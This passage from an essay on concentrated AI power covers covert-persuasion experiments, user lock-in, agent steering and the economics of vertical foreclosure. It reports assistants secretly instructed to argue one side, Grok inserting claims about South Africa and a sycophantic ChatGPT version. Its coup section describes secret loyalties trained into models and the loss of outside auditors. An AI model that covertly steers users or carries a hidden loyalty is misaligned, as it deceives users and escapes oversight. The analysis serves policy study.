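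These participants had agreed to talk with someone who was trying to change their minds, and did so for a median of 14 minutes. Most people don't use an assistant this way. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested something closer to daily use. The researchers built an assistant with web search, voice and file uploads, and paid 3,160 American voters to use it for whatever they liked. After four weeks, they secretly told one group's assistant to argue against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally. Everyone else kept an ordinary assistant, and at the end some of this second group had one openly persuasive conversation about the policy.

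Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. These shifts correspond to changes of about 1 and 21 percentage points in support for a payment of $1,500 a month. The 1-point estimate is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 points in the opposite direction to 3.7 points in the intended one.

The covert assistant raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never encountered the subject. When it came up, the sentences about it totaled a median of 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Greater exposure didn't seem to make the assistant much more persuasive. Users whose habits gave it the most openings encountered the argument more than twice as often as those whose habits gave it the fewest, but their views shifted no further.

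Hackenburg and colleagues measured the effect of a persuasive conversation once it is under way. Velez and colleagues also measured how often such conversations occur, so their experiment is a better guide to a general-purpose assistant with a billion users. Its results are fairly reassuring about the risk of a company quietly telling its model to promote one policy. It would be a mistake to extrapolate them to a billion people, where a 1-point shift would be ten million, because the experiment concerned one little-discussed policy in three American states, and Velez and colleagues expect smaller effects on issues where people have firmer views.

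In other respects, the experiment may understate what an interface holder could do. Velez and colleagues changed only the model's instructions, but a company could also train the model to be more persuasive. The test lasted eight weeks, while people may use the same assistant for years. The researchers also found that the interface itself could increase exposure. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had encountered the argument, so they added an economic story to the daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. By the end, 60% had encountered it. A company that owns a phone's home screen or a search page has far more room for such prompts.

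Users would provide some check. In May 2025, people quickly noticed when Grok, xAI's assistant, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball. Even the restrained assistant in the experiment seemed slightly more biased to its users, who were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. But they didn't use it measurably less during the eight weeks, perhaps because the researchers were paying them to have at least ten conversations a week.

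Neither experiment tested omission. An assistant that never mentions a competitor, or leaves out the strongest criticism of its owner, gives the user no argument to notice and resist. An owner can also influence public debate without addressing its own users. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that if rival campaigns all rely on the same few models, the companies that supply them can favour one side by deciding which positions campaigns can use the models to argue for.

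### Memory and the cost of leaving

A company that controls the interface learns about its users from the questions they ask, the documents they upload and the suggestions they accept. This information is much more detailed than what a cloud supplier learns about a developer's plans from its orders for chips. The interface company can use it to improve the product, and also to judge what will persuade a particular person or which rival services are gaining users.

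Some of the benefit comes from combining many people's data. In search, this benefit may be smaller than regulators have assumed. Using Bing's internal records, Allcott and colleagues estimated that giving Bing access to Google's search and click data would raise its click-through rate from 23.5% to 24.8%. They call this their most speculative finding, and it may not carry over to assistants, which learn from long conversations as well as clicks.

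Personal memory also ties users to a service. An assistant that has helped someone for two years may know about her allergies, her employer's style guide and her dispute with the landlord. Even a rival with a better model would give her worse help for the first few months unless she explained everything again. She would also have to reconnect her email, calendar and bank. Leaving gets harder with every month of use, and it is hardest for the people who rely on the assistant most. Businesses face a larger version of the problem. Fideres' *The AI boom is following a familiar script* warns that switching becomes more expensive as companies build workflows and agents around one model.

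So far, consumers don't behave as if they were locked in to one AI provider. In *Competition in Generative AI*, Egan, Russel and colleagues (2026) studied card payments by 174 million Americans up to April 2026. The major AI providers kept only 20% to 45% of their paying customers for a year, a smaller share than many other subscription businesses kept, and more people switched when a company released a major new model. Egan and colleagues conclude that switching costs are low and that consumers increasingly see the services as close substitutes.

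This is the best evidence against lock-in, but it covers only the 2.9% of consumers who paid for one of these services. Someone who cancels a subscription may keep using the free version with its memory intact. Subscribing to several services, which would protect people from depending on one, also became less common as each service gained capabilities. Memory has had little time to build up, so the ease of switching in early 2026 is weak evidence of how easily people will switch after using one assistant for five years.

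Users who switch assistants can carry over some of the information the old one has about them. Velez and colleagues asked participants who already used AI to have their old assistant write a "handoff document" describing their preferences, which the new assistant then read. This takes the user very little effort, and it could weaken lock-in considerably if it works well. But the old assistant's owner has no reason to make the document complete. The document also can't transfer permission to use the user's other accounts.

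### Agents that act for the user

An agent is an AI system that carries out a task instead of only describing how to do it. Someone searching for a hotel sees a page of results and can scroll past the first few, but if they tell an agent to book a quiet room near the station for under €150, they may see only the confirmation. The agent has searched some sites and ignored others, and without a list of results, the user can't tell whether a better room was available.

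The company that runs the agent exercises all three powers in that booking. It decides which hotels can reach the customer, chooses the one she gets and learns what she was willing to pay. Covert argument did poorly in the experiment by Velez and colleagues because the subject seldom came up and a passing remark changed few minds. But every purchase gives an agent an opportunity to favour somebody without having to change the user's mind. Besanson calls this steering and default routing, and argues that it is hard to observe and even harder to prove in court.

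Sellers may notice the effects of interface control before users do. If agents come to direct a large share of spending, Fideres expects their owners to demand price parity, which would bar merchants from offering lower prices elsewhere. A hotel that depended on agents for most of its bookings would find it hard to refuse, and guests who book without an agent would lose the discount.

Agents could also make defaults less important. Inattention keeps people on search engines they don't prefer, but it need not affect software, which can compare fifty offers. However, *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (2025) concluded that AI agents are hypersensitive to nudges such as defaults. It adapted a game, originally designed for people, in which players choose between baskets of prizes and can pay to see more of what is inside. In half the rounds, the game offered one basket as a default. A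 shop's website might therefore be able to steer an agent even if the agent's owner doesn't want to steer it.

Few studies have measured how real agents steer their users, and the case for concern rests mostly on incentives. Besanson judges Google and OpenAI to have the strongest incentives to favour their own services, and considers Microsoft more constrained since it began offering several companies' models in March 2026. These comparisons rest on assumed values, though, and Microsoft made its change voluntarily and could reverse it. An ordinary user, who books one room at a time, couldn't test an agent for bias, but an outside auditor could give it thousands of similar tasks and check whether it picks its owner's services more often than their price and quality justify.

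Users who distrust the agent that came with their phone can install another, and competition between agents would discourage the worst steering if the replacement can also open apps, read the screen and make payments. If the operating system's developer reserves those abilities for its own agent, users can get answers from another company's agent but still need the built-in one to carry out tasks for them.

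## Unaccountable power and what control of both ends adds

The owner of a phone's operating system could grant permissions to AI agents fairly for twenty years and never use its control over them against anyone. Whether that power would still be a problem depends on what makes power objectionable, and economists tend to answer that differently from political philosophers.

### What makes power unaccountable

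Republican political philosophy (named for ancient Rome, not the American party) treats power over others as a problem even when it is unused. Its standard example is a slave who can do as he likes only because his kindly master lets him. *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* (Pettit, 2024) contrasts this view with two others. Thomas Hobbes thought that an obstacle makes people unfree only when it stops them from doing what they want, which implies that a prisoner could become free by learning to like prison. Isaiah Berlin compared options to doors and held that a free person must have all of them open, including those he has no wish to go through. Pettit adds that nobody else should have the power to shut them. A doorkeeper who has never shut a door still has what Pettit calls standby control, because people get through only as long as he allows it.

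Pettit calls this domination. One agent, which may be a company, dominates another to the extent that it can interfere in the other's choices at its own discretion, "with little or no difficulty or danger". It can interfere by removing an option, attaching a penalty that makes it a different and worse option, or misleading the person about what the options are. The theory fits search engines and assistants well because misleading people counts as interference. Hamilton (2025), in *Digital Domination*, applies the theory to advertising and social media algorithms, and cites Pettit's earlier remark that a doorkeeper can also jam a door or hide it.

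Defined loosely, domination is everywhere, because a muscular neighbour could knock you down and a stranger could take the last seat in the café. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) calls this the problem of "cheap domination" and describes several replies. Some philosophers count as power only what a person can do without risking punishment, so a law against assault greatly reduces the neighbour's power. Frank Lovett argued in his early work that someone who can easily leave a relationship hardly depends on it. Others restrict domination to cases involving basic interests, which excludes the café seat.

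Pettit's definition depends on whether interference is dangerous for whoever interferes, and a theory of accountability can explain where that danger comes from. Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, wrote about European institutions, but his account works for companies too. Accountability is a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament, an auditor or a journalist. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct to the forum, which can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may then face consequences. These can include bad publicity as well as fines. Bad publicity ruined the career of Edith Cresson, a European commissioner whom critics accused of nepotism. A body other than the forum can also impose the consequences, as when an ombudsman exposes mismanagement and leaves parliament to act on it.

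For Bovens, accountability also requires that some consequence be possible. He does not count transparency alone, because nobody in particular has to examine what an organisation publishes, or consultation, because it happens before a decision and accountability comes after. By this standard, an AI company that publishes its assistant's instructions or invites comments on a new policy has not yet made itself accountable to anyone, though these steps can help someone who has the power to hold it accountable.

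Combining Pettit and Bovens gives a workable definition. A company has unaccountable power over people when it can remove, worsen or misrepresent options that matter greatly to them at will, and they have no forum that could make it explain itself and face consequences if the explanation is bad. Each of these conditions comes in degrees. A forum counts only if the affected people can use it. For example, shareholders can question and dismiss a chief executive, but that does little for a start-up whose API access she has ended.

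The threat of losing customers also restrains a company, but a cloud provider that keeps serving OpenAI because it needs the revenue doesn't have to justify its decisions to OpenAI, and it may treat a small developer quite differently. Marciniak proposes a similar test for what he calls private governance, in which a company's terms and technical choices work like public rules. He sees the greatest risk where a service is important to economic or social life, its provider is hard to replace, its decisions are opaque and there is no effective review. Opacity matters because people can't challenge a decision they don't know about.

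Republican theorists mostly deny that a powerful party can reduce its domination by restraining itself. On that view, a contract that a court would enforce reduces a company's domination, but the company's own usage policy, which it can rewrite, does not. That view is probably too strict. The political scientist Ian Shapiro gives the example of a playground bully who could beat up any of the smaller children but is known to attack only the black children. It seems odd to say that he dominates all of them equally. A company's record is some evidence of what it will do next year, but much weaker evidence of what its next owner will do.

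### Power without market power

A company can have market power without unaccountable power. A local water supplier may have no competitors but still answer to a regulator that sets its prices and hears complaints. AI raises the opposite possibility, that a company could do great harm to people while giving a competition authority little to object to.

Suppose a company supplies nearly all of a country's AI at cost, its assistant is better than anything a rival could offer, and its managers sincerely want to do good. The company has market power because it could raise its prices, but it doesn't use that power, and American law lets a company keep a monopoly it won with a better product. It still decides every day whether a particular newspaper, hospital or opposition party can use something they can't do without. If it closes one journalist's account, its prices, quality and revenue barely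 change. Market power concerns the terms a company offers its customers in general, and a company can ruin a single customer without changing those terms. A tribunal that could order the company to restore the journalist's account would make it more accountable without changing its market power.

Suppose an assistant has 5% of the market, but its users include every minister in the government. Its owner can't raise the price, because the ministers could switch in an afternoon. But the assistant could leave an option out of a briefing or make it look more expensive than it is, and the owner could read drafts of next month's budget. Ministers are an unusually strong forum, since they can summon the managers or change the law, so this power lasts only until somebody notices. That may take a while, and being able to switch protects users only if they know they have a reason to. It is uncertain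 how much a slanted briefing would change policy. Covert argument barely changed American voters' views in the experiment by Velez and colleagues, but a minister who has to decide soon and hasn't read the file may be easier to influence.

AI companies could hold great power even if they compete fiercely. *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a scenario for 2045 in which the world economy has grown by 10% a year to $672 trillion and four AI companies have automated about 6% of it. Each takes in $10 trillion a year but keeps only 1% as profit, roughly the margin of an American grocery store. None has monopoly power, yet the paper calls them "immensely powerful". A regulator that looked only at profit margins would have no reason to worry about them.

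### The argument about holding both ends

Neither the benevolent monopolist nor the ministers' assistant needs joint control. The case for treating joint control as a danger of its own has four premises:

1. Control of compute gives a company discretion over who can build and serve frontier AI.
2. Control of an interface gives it discretion over which AI people reach and what that AI does.
3. A company that holds both no longer depends on an independent supplier or distributor, who might refuse to go along with it, expose it or help somebody replace it.
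4. The remaining checks, which are exit, rivals, staff, the press and the law, are weak.

If these are true, joint control leads to unaccountable power. All four are partly true, and the objections show how far each one holds.

Goldstein and Salib give good reasons to doubt that controlling compute would let anyone decide who builds AI. Catching up to the best models costs far less than building them first. OpenAI spent more than $100 million training GPT-4, the best model of 2023, and in late 2024 DeepSeek reported training a much better one for just over $5 million. That figure excludes the research behind the model, but Goldstein and Salib point out that others can now use the results. They cite an estimate that training costs halve every eight months. Performance also rises much more slowly than compute, so a developer with far fewer chips can build a model nearly as good as the best.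 If they are right, denying a developer the newest chips would leave it about six months behind instead of putting it out of business.

Most people writing emails would hardly notice a six-month lag, but it would matter much more to a bank defending itself against hackers or a developer whose customers always want the best model. Goldstein and Salib also limit their argument to models and agree that chips and cloud computing look more concentrated. Followers need chips to serve their customers even if training was cheap. Still, no company owns more than about a quarter of the world's AI compute. The premise about compute is therefore true of a developer that has no other supplier during a shortage, but not of the industry as a whole.

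The premise about interfaces is stronger for agents, which need permissions from the operating system, than for chatbots like ChatGPT, which found its audience on other companies' devices. A platform's openness today also doesn't show that it will stay open, because a company that is still trying to attract users and developers has good reason to leave much of its discretion unused. Stucke and Ezrachi describe big platforms attracting users and then closing in *Antitrust & AI supply chains*. By their account, Google opened Android to phone makers and developers, then tightened its terms once the system ran on about three quarters of the world's mobile devices. Phone makers that wanted Google's app store then had to use Google's version of Android and preload its search engine and browser.

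### What an independent partner can do

The premise about independent partners distinguishes joint control from control of one end. Suppose the company behind a popular assistant decides to favour one party before an election. If it rents its model from another developer, that developer may notice the odd instructions and withdraw the model. If it reaches people through another company's phone, the phone's maker can test the assistant, ask questions and choose another, as Apple could with Gemini in Siri. Such partners resemble the forums that Bovens describes, because they often have a contractual right to information and can end the deal. A company that owns everything from the servers to the user interface can keep the matter among its own employees.

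The FTC's study of AI partnerships describes a clause that effectively stopped a developer from keeping a substantially better model for its direct customers. The clause was presumably there to protect the cloud partner's sales, but it also limited what the developer could hold back from everyone else. If one company had owned both businesses, it would have had no reason to write that clause.

But business partners protect their own interests, not the public's. A cloud company whose customer pays on time has little reason to ask what that customer's model tells voters. The cloud company may also be the stronger party. Stucke and Ezrachi thought Microsoft had the upper hand over OpenAI in 2024. They quote Microsoft's chief executive as saying, "We are below them, above them, around them", and report the concern that OpenAI would be unable to operate if Microsoft withheld its cloud. OpenAI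 has since found other suppliers, and Goldstein and Salib say the two companies are in conflict as often as they collaborate. Still, the episode shows that an independent supplier can be another gatekeeper as well as another source of oversight.

Users can pay more when separate monopolists control compute and the assistant than when one company controls both. Suppose that 100 − *p* million people will subscribe to an assistant at a price of *p* dollars a month, and that serving them costs nothing. A company that owns both the compute and the assistant earns the most by charging $50, which brings in 50 million subscribers and $2.5 billion a month. If separate monopolists own them, the compute owner earns the most by charging the assistant's owner $50 per subscriber. The assistant's owner adds its own margin to that cost and charges users $75. Only 25 million people then subscribe, and the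 two companies together take in less than $1.9 billion a month. Both users and owners are worse off because each company sets its margin without counting the sales the other loses, a problem economists call double marginalisation.

Separating ownership of compute and user interfaces also doubles the number of companies that can refuse to serve a user, because either owner can cut the user off. Separation helps only against conduct that one owner would need the other to support, or that the other might notice and stop, such as secretly slanting answers or keeping a better model in reserve. The case against joint control has to rest on conduct of this kind.

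### Whether the other checks are weak

Several companies now control both compute and user interfaces, and they may discipline one another better than separate owners of each would. If Google's assistant became deceptive, people could move to Microsoft's or Meta's, and either company would be eager to publicise the problem. This protects users who can see the problem and switch easily, and the payment data that Egan and colleagues studied suggest that many subscribers still can. It does less for someone with an individual grievance, because none of the companies has to answer to her.

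Philosophers have argued over a similar situation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Andreas Schmidt's example of two equally matched gunslingers, where whoever draws first can kill the other. Schmidt says they dominate each other, while critics think the word should be kept for unequal relationships. Whichever view is right, the townspeople are no match for either gunslinger. Competition between AI companies helps as much as it does because the companies need their customers, whereas the gunslingers don't need the townspeople.

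Rivals can also act alike without conspiring. Lovett uses the term "latent team" for people who have made no agreement but can count on one another to act together. In the encyclopedia's example, a homeless man who walks into an expensive restaurant to use the toilet can expect the staff and diners to join in removing him. AI companies that share government customers and a fear of bad publicity might all drop a controversial user within a week, in which case switching companies wouldn't help the user.

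The other checks vary widely in strength. Employees can refuse an order or leak it, and until recently a company needed many of them to do anything complicated. That protection weakens as AI takes over more of the engineering. The press can act as a forum and works well when the evidence is visible, as when Grok began bringing up South Africa in conversations about baseball. Journalists would find it much harder to show that an assistant was leaving something out, and many of them depend on the same companies to reach readers.

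Hamilton thinks even strong states struggle to hold technology companies to account, because the companies work across borders and release products faster than national institutions can respond. This may underrate what states can do when they try. The FTC made five of the most important AI companies hand over their contracts, and the EU ordered Google to open parts of Android. The greater difficulty is timing, since courts usually act after the harm, although the prospect of a judgment may deter other companies.

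The remaining checks are therefore weak against conduct that is hidden, quick or aimed at a few people, though fairly strong against an open refusal to serve a large customer. Joint control makes the most difference when the conduct is hidden, because a business partner might have been the only outsider able to notice it.

### Six capacities

Control of compute and interfaces gives a company at least six capacities that could harm others. Some of them need only one end.

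| Capacity | How a company might use it | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Excluding rivals | It makes a competing developer wait for chips and denies its assistant permission to operate other apps | Either end, but holding both closes the ways round |
| Steering users | Its assistant books the company's own services or leaves out criticism of them | Interface |
| Observing people and rivals | It records what users ask and how much computing capacity other developers order | Each end shows something different |
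| Withholding the strongest models | It uses its best model internally and sells an older one | Compute, owned or rented |
| Cutting off access | It closes an account, ends an API contract or removes an app from its store | Either end |
| Reinvesting in compute | Subscriptions and advertising pay for chips, and records of use help to improve the next model | Both ends |

A rival blocked from one route can often take another, as OpenAI did when it built an audience without a phone of its own. A start-up is in a worse position if the same competitor owns the only cloud it can afford and the phones its customers use. Without refusing anything, that competitor could deliver chips three months late and keep a permission "under review". Both delays would look like ordinary business, but together they could put the start-up out of business. Whether this would be profitable is disputed, since a company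 with a monopoly on either compute or user interfaces can sometimes collect the whole monopoly profit there.

A company that controls only the interface can steer users, but controlling compute as well gives it more ways to do so. A company that rents a model can usually change the model's instructions, while one that trains its own can also shape what the model tends to recommend. If the steering came from training, an outsider who obtained the instructions would find nothing suspicious in them.

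A company can also learn more about a rival by combining what it sees across its businesses. Its cloud business shows how much capacity the rival has ordered for next quarter, and its app store shows how quickly people are installing the rival's product. The company's model is a third source if the rival builds on it. Stucke and Ezrachi point out that a start-up using another company's API sends over its users' prompts and receives only the model's output in return. The company could know that a product was succeeding before the start-up's own investors did, in time to copy it or buy it. Stucke and Ezrachi list acquiring, copying and killing rivals among the tactics that helped the big platforms stay dominant.

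A company with enough compute could withhold its strongest model and secretly use it for financial trading or its own research, even without an interface. Interfaces matter here mainly because they bring in money. A developer that depends on API sales has to offer its best model or risk losing customers to a competitor that does, whereas a company with a billion users can charge them for answers and keep the model to itself. If Goldstein and Salib are right about how quickly followers catch up, the advantage would last about six months, long enough to find and exploit many weaknesses in other people's software.

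A company that controls either compute or user interfaces can cut someone off, and controlling both makes this worse mostly for those who depend on it for both. A small business might use one company for its cloud storage, its AI model and its app store listing. If the company's automated system wrongly flags the business for fraud, the business could lose all three at once and be able to appeal only to the company that made the mistake.

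Reinvestment is the capacity that depends most on joint control. Marciniak describes a cycle in which compute leads to better models, better models attract customers, and customers' payments finance the next generation of infrastructure. Stucke and Ezrachi expect data to work in the same way, with each new developer on an API sending information that improves the model and attracts more developers.

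Goldstein and Salib think the data half of this cycle no longer matters much. Developers now improve models largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and training strengthens the reasoning that led to correct ones. This requires well-designed problems, and ordinary user data is "to a first approximation, irrelevant". Training too heavily on what people like can even make a model worse, as OpenAI found when a version of ChatGPT became sycophantic. As an exception, Goldstein and Salib suggest that a model learning to be an electrician might have to watch a human through a camera and direct their work. Agents that fill in forms and book hotels already produce similar records of which attempts succeeded in the real world, so interface data may become more valuable again.

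The money half of the cycle is more robust. Google can buy chips with its advertising revenue, while Anthropic relies on investors and long contracts, but investors have been generous so far. In 2017 Google had the money, the data centres and the newly invented transformer, the design behind today's language models. Goldstein and Salib call it the obvious candidate for AI monopolist at the time. OpenAI and Anthropic overtook it with outside capital, some of it from Google's competitors and later from Google itself. Internal revenue would matter most in a downturn, when a company like Google could keep buying chips while its rivals had to stop.

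### Coups and gradual disempowerment

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how a small group could use AI to take over a government. Seizing power has always required many people's cooperation, so soldiers or officials can stop a coup by refusing to take part. Advanced AI could do their work instead. The paper highlights three risks: leaders could replace staff with AI systems loyal only to them, someone could train a secret loyalty into systems that others rely on, or a few people could have exclusive access to AI that is superhuman at tasks such as planning, hacking and weapons design.

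Joint control adds little to the danger of a leader replacing officials with loyal AI systems, since a head of state could buy those systems from a company with no consumer products. Exclusive access to a powerful model depends much more on compute than on interfaces. A group would need enough chips to gain a decisive lead and then run very many copies of the model, and it might prefer to have no public users who could see what the model can do. Interface revenue might help pay for the chips, but military funding might also do so.

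Controlling both compute and the interface would matter most for secret loyalties. The conspirators would need compute to train the model and wide distribution to get it into ministries, companies and armed forces before they used it. Outside companies that host or resell a model are among the few who might test it for hidden behaviour, and joint control removes some of them. Davidson and colleagues recommend auditing models for secret loyalties and giving several independent parties access to powerful capabilities, both of which would make up for part of that loss. The interface could also help in a coup. Coup leaders used to send troops to seize the radio station, and a company that ran a country's main assistant and messaging service would already control the modern equivalent, though it would still need some kind of armed force to take power.

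*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes a loss of control that nobody plans. Governments and companies treat people tolerably well partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. As AI takes over more of these roles, people lose the influence that being needed gave them. Kulveit and colleagues liken this to a scenario from Critch and Russell (2023), in which competition pushes institutions to automate their work and to prefer dealing with other automated companies, which are faster.

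Gradual disempowerment does not require joint control. A thousand small AI companies would put institutions under the same pressure to automate, perhaps more. Some philosophers would say that market forces can dominate people in such a case, but Pettit thinks only an agent can dominate. The definition of unaccountable power used here also requires someone who makes the decisions. Gradual disempowerment is therefore largely a separate problem, and it could happen even if every AI company were accountable for its decisions.

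Concentration could make widespread automation either more or less likely. A company that supplied both the models and the assistants could automate many kinds of work at once, and people who relied on its assistants for information would find it harder to organise against the change. On the other hand, *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that the gradual scenarios share an assumption of uninterrupted technological progress. A few companies with most of the world's compute could interrupt that progress more easily than a thousand competitors, each afraid of falling behind. But they would have to give up a great deal of money, so they would probably do it only if a government could make them.

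## Vertical foreclosure in theory

A cloud company that also runs an assistant could give a competing assistant slower chips, and a phone company with its own assistant could keep a competing one off its home screen. Both would be vertical foreclosure, in which a company active at two levels of a supply chain denies or worsens rivals' access to an input (input foreclosure) or to customers (customer foreclosure). The company usually loses the rival's business or makes its own phone less attractive by doing this, and economists disagree about when the gains outweigh those losses.

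### One monopoly profit

In the 1950s and 1960s, economists were generally suspicious of companies that combined two levels of a supply chain. They feared that a monopolist at one level would use its position to take over the next. Chicago School scholars, including Robert Bork and Richard Posner, answered that a monopolist usually gains nothing by this, because final customers will pay only a limited amount and the monopolist can already collect the whole monopoly profit at its own level.

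Suppose that people will buy *Q* = 10 − *P* million units of an AI service at a price of *P* dollars, and that each unit costs $2 in computing to provide. One company owns all the compute and sells it to many assistants. The assistants have no other costs, and competition forces them to resell at the price they pay. The compute owner maximises its profit, (*P* − 2)(10 − *P*) million dollars, by charging $6, which sells 4 million units and earns $16 million. If the owner bought one assistant and cut off the others, it would face the same customers and the same costs, so it would still charge $6 and earn $16 million.

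Cutting off rival assistants could reduce the compute owner's profit, because a rival that costs less to run, or that appeals to people who dislike the owner's assistant, helps the owner sell more compute.

The result depends on several conditions, which *Competitive Effects of Vertical Integration* (Riordan, 2005) reviews. The final product must need a fixed amount of the monopolist's input. This isn't quite true of AI, since a developer facing expensive compute can switch to a smaller model. The monopolist must also be free to set its own price and strong enough to make take-it-or-leave-it offers.

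Riordan describes a 1992 study of American railways by Grimm, Winston and Evans that casts doubt on those last conditions. One railway had the only line from A to B but competed with others from B to C. Customers shipping goods from A to C did significantly better when there was more competition between B and C, which shouldn't have mattered if the monopolist could take its whole profit between A and B. Riordan suggests that regulators may have limited the monopolist's rates, or that the other railways could bargain for a share of the profit.

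Some AI interfaces may be like a railway whose rates are capped. If a messaging service is free and its owner can't charge rival assistants for access, the owner may earn something from advertising but can't collect a monopoly profit from the service directly, so it has more reason to favour an assistant it can charge for.

### How a merger can lower prices

The Chicago School also argued that combining two levels can benefit users, because it ends the double marginalisation described earlier. If separate monopolists owned the compute and the only assistant in this market, the compute owner would charge the assistant's owner $6 a unit, and the assistant's owner would charge users $8. People would buy only 2 million units, so the compute owner would earn $8 million and the assistant's owner $4 million, for a total of $12 million. If the two merged, they would charge users $6 and earn $16 million.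 The difference between what the service is worth to users and what they pay would also rise, from $2 million to $8 million.

The two companies could also solve this problem without merging if the compute owner charged $2 a unit plus a large fixed fee. The assistant's owner would then choose a price of $6, and the companies could divide the $16 million through the fee. However, Riordan points out that a supplier who doesn't know how much its customer can earn will find it hard to set the right terms.

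The large compute contracts of 2026 may already remove part of the double margin. A developer that owes a cloud company a minimum payment whether or not it uses the chips has little reason to economise on them until it reaches that minimum. A merger between the two would then remove less of the double margin than the headline price of compute suggests. Double margins are probably a bigger problem for small developers, who typically pay for each API request.

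The evidence on double margins is mixed. Riordan cites studies in which American cable companies that owned programming sold more subscriptions, as the theory predicts. He also cites a study of yoghurt that found no double margin between manufacturers and shops.

### When foreclosure pays

Salop and Scheffman (1983) argued in *Raising Rivals' Costs* that a company can profit from raising its rivals' costs even if they all survive. A rival with higher costs soon sells less or charges more, which lets the company raise its own price or win customers. Economists had worried more about predatory pricing, in which a company sells at a loss until its rivals give up. That is expensive for a large seller and may never pay off. Raising rivals' costs can be much cheaper. For example, a compulsory product standard might exclude competitors while costing the dominant company almost nothing.

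Salop and Scheffman showed that raising rivals' costs is profitable if it raises the market price by more than it raises the dominant company's own average cost. They conceded in a footnote that the tactic doesn't help a complete monopolist whose customers need its input in fixed proportions, but they thought few industries fit this description. AI compute doesn't, since even Google owns only about a quarter of the total.

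A company that supplies itself can also raise its rivals' costs by buying up a scarce input. If a company with its own data centres rented a lot of extra capacity, it could push up the rent for everyone else while its existing machines cost no more to run. This would be hard to detect during a shortage, because a company that needed the capacity would do the same.

In *Equilibrium Vertical Foreclosure*, Ordover, Saloner and Salop (1990) set out to show that foreclosure could occur in a fully specified model despite the Chicago criticisms. Suppose two equally good cloud companies compete to supply two assistants, which keeps the price of compute close to its cost. One cloud company then buys one assistant and stops supplying the other. The remaining cloud company now has a captive customer and can raise its price, so the independent assistant pays more even though it still has a willing supplier.

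The weak point in this argument is that the merged company may not want to stay out of the market. Once the other cloud company raises its price, the merged company could undercut it slightly and win a profitable customer. Hart and Tirole (1990) noted in *Vertical Integration and Market Foreclosure* that some theories of foreclosure assume an integrated supplier can commit not to do this, and they built a theory that doesn't need the assumption.

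### The monopolist's commitment problem

In Hart and Tirole's theory, a monopolist supplier has trouble collecting the single monopoly profit because its customers don't trust it. *A Primer on Foreclosure* (Rey and Tirole, 2006) compares the supplier to a patent owner. The first company to buy a licence will pay a lot only if it trusts the owner not to sell licences to everybody else afterwards.

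Suppose the compute monopolist from the earlier example, with costs of $2 per unit, supplies two assistants. It wants to sell each assistant 2 million units for $12 million, which would keep the retail price at $6. But once the first assistant has signed, the monopolist can secretly offer the second 3 million units. The retail price then falls to $5. The monopolist and the second assistant together earn $9 million on their deal instead of $8 million, while the first assistant takes in only $10 million from units for which it paid $12 million.

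The assistants expect this and refuse to pay $12 million. In the outcome Rey and Tirole find most plausible, each buys about 2.67 million units, the retail price is $4.67, and the monopolist earns $14.2 million instead of $16 million. The problem gets worse with more assistants. With nine, the price would fall to $2.80 and the monopolist would earn less than $6 million.

Buying one of the assistants solves the monopolist's problem. Any sale to the rival assistant would now take profit from the monopolist's own, so it sells 4 million units through its own assistant and none to the rival. The price goes back up to $6. Foreclosure in this case lets the monopolist collect its original monopoly profit in full, at the expense of users and the excluded rival, but doesn't create a second monopoly profit.

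A rival that could buy from a less efficient cloud company would fare better. Hart and Tirole found that the merged company would then offer the rival as much as that company would have, at a slightly lower price. The merged company would keep the rival as a customer and still favour its own assistant, so continued supply doesn't prove that a merger was harmless.

Rey and Tirole show that the commitment problem arises when a monopolist sells to competing companies that then serve the public, as a compute monopolist does. A monopolist that deals with the public directly, as an interface monopolist does, can set the final price itself. In theory, then, the owner of a compute monopoly has a reason to buy an assistant, but the owner of an interface monopoly has much less reason to buy compute.

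One obvious remedy is for a regulator to make the compute monopolist offer every assistant the same terms. This would end secret discounts, but Rey and Tirole warn that the monopolist could then keep the price at $6. Riordan is less sure that equal terms would have this effect, because a favoured customer may pay a high fixed fee for a low price per unit, and its competitors may not want that deal even when they have a right to it.

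Experiments by Martin, Norman and Snyder, which Riordan describes, give the theory some support. Participants played suppliers and distributors. Secret deals made it hard for a monopolist to restrict sales, and merged companies did better. But distributors often rejected offers that left them almost nothing, so suppliers rarely captured the entire profit. Hortaçsu and Syverson studied the American cement and concrete industries and found that concrete prices tended to fall as more producers combined the two businesses. Efficiency gains seem to have outweighed any foreclosure there.

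### Scarce supplies and future entrants

Hart and Tirole also considered suppliers that can't meet demand, which is closer to the position of cloud companies in 2026. A developer may then merge with a supplier to secure scarce capacity. Other developers lose a possible supplier, and one of them may close. If it does, the remaining independent supplier has fewer customers and may stop investing, which would reduce total capacity and raise prices. To prevent this, the independent supplier might merge with the threatened developer. One merger could therefore lead to others even if no company intended to monopolise the market.

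In this version, prices rise only if a company leaves the market. Until then, the merger mainly changes who gets the chips and the profits. Hart and Tirole advised authorities to look most closely at mergers that involve large or efficient companies, and at those where the supplier had previously done a lot of business with companies outside the merger.

A monopolist may also foreclose a rival to protect the monopoly it already has. Carlton and Waldman show in *The Strategic Use of Tying to Preserve and Create Market Power* that a monopolist can tie a second product to its first, so that customers have to take both, and thereby preserve its original monopoly in later years or extend it into an emerging market. Fumagalli and Motta similarly conclude that refusing to supply a rival can reduce a company's profit now but discourage future competition in the market for the input it sells.

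Suppose our compute monopolist would earn $16 million this year if it supplied an efficient rival assistant, but only $12 million if it refused, as the Chicago argument predicts. A new cloud company may enter next year, but it needs a large customer. If the rival assistant is still operating, the new company enters and the monopolist's profit falls to $6 million. Otherwise the new company doesn't enter and the monopolist earns another $12 million. Over the two years, the monopolist earns $22 million by supplying the rival and $24 million by refusing, so refusal is more profitable once we include its effect on entry, which the Chicago argument leaves out.

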